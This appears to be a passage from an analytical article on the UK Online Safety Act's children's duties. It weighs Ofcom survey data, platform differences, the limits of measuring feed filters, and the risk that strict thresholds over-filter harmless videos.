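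MLex's *UK age checks expand rapidly but child safety gaps persist, Ofcom says* (2026) reports that 32 services completed more than 69 million age checks from July to December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. But Ofcom warned that systems that infer age from a user's activity may be missing significant numbers of children. Its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) concludes that highly effective checks work when platforms implement them properly.

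The filtered feed should be the default, so a child who never sees an age check may still be protected. Mistaking a child for an adult is the dangerous error, because even an excellent content filter can't protect a child who receives the adult feed.

### What children reported before and after

Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) compares two waves of a survey, the first in March and April 2025 and the second in November and December, about four months after the duties began. The survey uses an online panel of children aged 8 to 17, according to Ofcom's *Children's experiences of using online services*. The researchers based the main questions about harm on a list of harmful kinds of content, which they gave to 11- to 17-year-olds without showing examples. They asked which kinds the children had encountered in the previous four weeks.

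| Children aged 11 to 17 | Before the duties | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled any harmful content from the list | 70% | 73% |
| Recalled the most harmful kinds | 30% | 31% |
| Recalled bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Recalled inappropriate content that upset, scared or made them uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |
| Met harmful content in a personal feed | 37% | 35% |
| Met harmful content in someone's comments | 14% | 21% |

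Bir (2026) makes clear that the 35% is a share of the children who recalled harmful content, so about 26% of all 11- to 17-year-olds recalled coming across it in a feed, about the same as before the duties. Feeds were the most common route, but most of the children who recalled harmful content didn't name them.

The fall from 29% to 24% is the most encouraging result. Ofcom suggests it may reflect a reduction in the most extreme material. But recall of the most harmful kinds didn't fall when children were shown a list, so some children may have become less likely to describe such material as upsetting.

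Ofcom published its first statutory review, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), on 22 October. Nation.Cymru's *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* reports that the share of children who encountered harmful content had not changed significantly in the nine months after the duties began. In the four weeks before they were surveyed, 14% of 11- to 17-year-olds had seen suicide or self-harm content and 23% had seen eating disorder content. Ofcom found no new evidence that the severity of the harm had changed.

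### Weak filters or too few of them

These results are good evidence that the new rules didn't quickly produce a large fall in the number of children who encountered harmful content, but much weaker evidence about whether feed filters work.

Part of the problem is that the measure counts a child as exposed whether they saw one harmful item or fifty. If a child would see an average of six harmful items in four weeks, independently of one another, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−6), or 99.8%. If a filter halves the average to three, the chance is still 95%. On average, exposed children recalled nearly five different kinds of harmful content, so many of them probably saw several items. A filter could have removed much of the harmful content they would have seen without changing the headline figure.

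The headline figure of 73% also includes content that a feed filter can't block. A quarter of the children who had seen harmful content named WhatsApp, which children mainly use for messaging. If the children's answers about how they came across the content are complete, even a perfect filter could have lowered the 73% by only about 26 percentage points.

The results are also uncertain because they depend on what children noticed and remembered. New age checks and news about online safety may have made children more likely to notice harmful content or to call it that. Some children may have forgotten a video they scrolled past in two seconds. The survey results don't show how many of the recalled videos met the Act's definitions.

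The duties also began across the whole country at once, so there was no group of similar British children without them. Events between the two waves may also have changed exposure. Some children told Ofcom that footage of the fatal shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 had affected them. Without the duties, exposure might have risen further or stayed the same. A matching survey in another country would give some idea of the trend without the duties, although no country would be a perfect comparison.

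Even a reliable estimate of the change wouldn't separate weak filters from weak adoption. If feeds account for a share s of harmful encounters, platforms apply proper filters to a share a of children's viewing, and those filters remove a share e of the harmful items, then

reduction in harmful encounters = s × a × e

If s is 35%, a filter that removes 90% of harmful items but covers 10% of viewing reduces encounters by about 3%. A filter that removes 10% of harmful items but covers 90% of viewing has the same effect. A platform with the first filter needs to extend it to more viewing, while a platform with the second needs a better classifier or a lower threshold. A survey of children can't show which problem a platform has.

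To separate the two, independent reviewers could label random samples of what children's accounts received before and after a platform changed its filter. They would also need to know which accounts had the filter switched on. Ofcom can demand some of this information. Bir reports that Ofcom sent Meta, TikTok and YouTube legally binding requests about how they detect harmful content and keep it from children.

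### TikTok, YouTube and the other platforms

Results for individual services varied much more than the average. Among children who recalled the most harmful kinds of content, the share who had seen it on TikTok rose from 35% to 42%, while YouTube's fell from 32% to 25% and Facebook's from 30% to 23%. Among all 11- to 17-year-olds, the share rose from about 10% to 13% for TikTok and fell from about 10% to 8% for YouTube. The same law covered all three services, so the differences must come from something else, such as their filters, their content or how much time children spent on them.

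TikTok's total is high partly because so many children use it. Similar shares of each service's child users said they had seen harmful content there (60% for TikTok and 61% for X), but 65% of children used TikTok and only 14% used X.

In spring 2026 Ofcom pressed Facebook, YouTube, Snap, Roblox and TikTok to protect children better. Quinn reports in *TikTok and YouTube 'not making websites safer for children'* that TikTok and YouTube maintained their feeds were "already safe for children" and committed to no significant changes. YouTube pointed to a timer that lets parents limit scrolling through its Shorts feed, according to BBC Newsround. TikTok called it "very disappointing" that Ofcom hadn't acknowledged features such as the app's block on direct messages for under-16s.

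Neither feature addresses Ofcom's question about the feed. A timer may reduce the number of harmful videos a child sees, but it doesn't change which videos the recommender selects. Blocking messages protects against a different danger. Meta went somewhat further and promised to extend some of its controls on sensitive content to more of its service, according to Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online*.

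In July 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into TikTok, including how it protects children from harmful content and how it tells children from adults. Eastern Eye reports that the October review didn't cover the period of the spring campaign, so it can't show whether the campaign worked. The review did find less harmful content on YouTube, Pinterest and Facebook, and in games such as Minecraft and Call of Duty. This suggests that progress is possible under the current rules, but doesn't establish that feed filters caused it.

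The government plans to ban under-16s from Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Facebook and X from spring 2027. The filters on those services would then mainly protect 16- and 17-year-olds, along with any younger children who got past the ban.

### The incentive to remove too much

A platform risks a fine if it misses harmful content, but a child is unlikely to notice or complain if a harmless video is filtered out. If a miss counts 19 times as much as a wrong removal, as in the earlier example, the threshold is 0.05. If legal risk raises that to 199 times, the threshold falls to 0.005, and the platform has reason to remove videos that are 99% likely to be harmless. Some of this shift is the purpose of the law, since the platform otherwise bears little of the harm to children. But if the legal risk is greater than the actual harm, the filter will be too strict.

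Rebel News, a partisan outlet critical of the Act, reports in *Ofcom finds no significant change for children* (2026) that Ofcom, in its own review, proposes adding body stigma and the glorification of depression to priority content and warns that platforms might respond by restricting or avoiding these subjects altogether. The article also cites a report in the magazine *Reason* that age gates have already restricted access to news reports, a Reddit forum and historic artwork. Those examples concern adults who have to prove their age, so they aren't direct evidence about children's feeds, but they do show how broadly platforms may interpret the rules.

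Videos about depression would be hard for any classifier to judge. One that romanticises despair may use most of the same words as one in which a teenager describes getting through a bad winter, and the second might help a child who feels alone. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Issues First Statutory Report On Child Safety* (2026) advises companies that they may need more human moderation because the harm depends on context.

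The Code already treats priority content and identified non-designated content alike in the feed, so the change would mostly affect which platforms have to filter these subjects. Platforms could still demote a doubtful video instead of excluding it, which would do less harm to the teenager who posted it and to children who might want to find it.

Ofcom's headline figures count the harmful content that reached children but omit the harmless content that filters blocked. If platforms responded to the October findings by lowering every threshold, the next survey could show a real improvement while children lost access to videos about recovery, sex education or the news. To measure that loss, the reviewers who label samples of children's feeds would also need to label a sample of the excluded videos.
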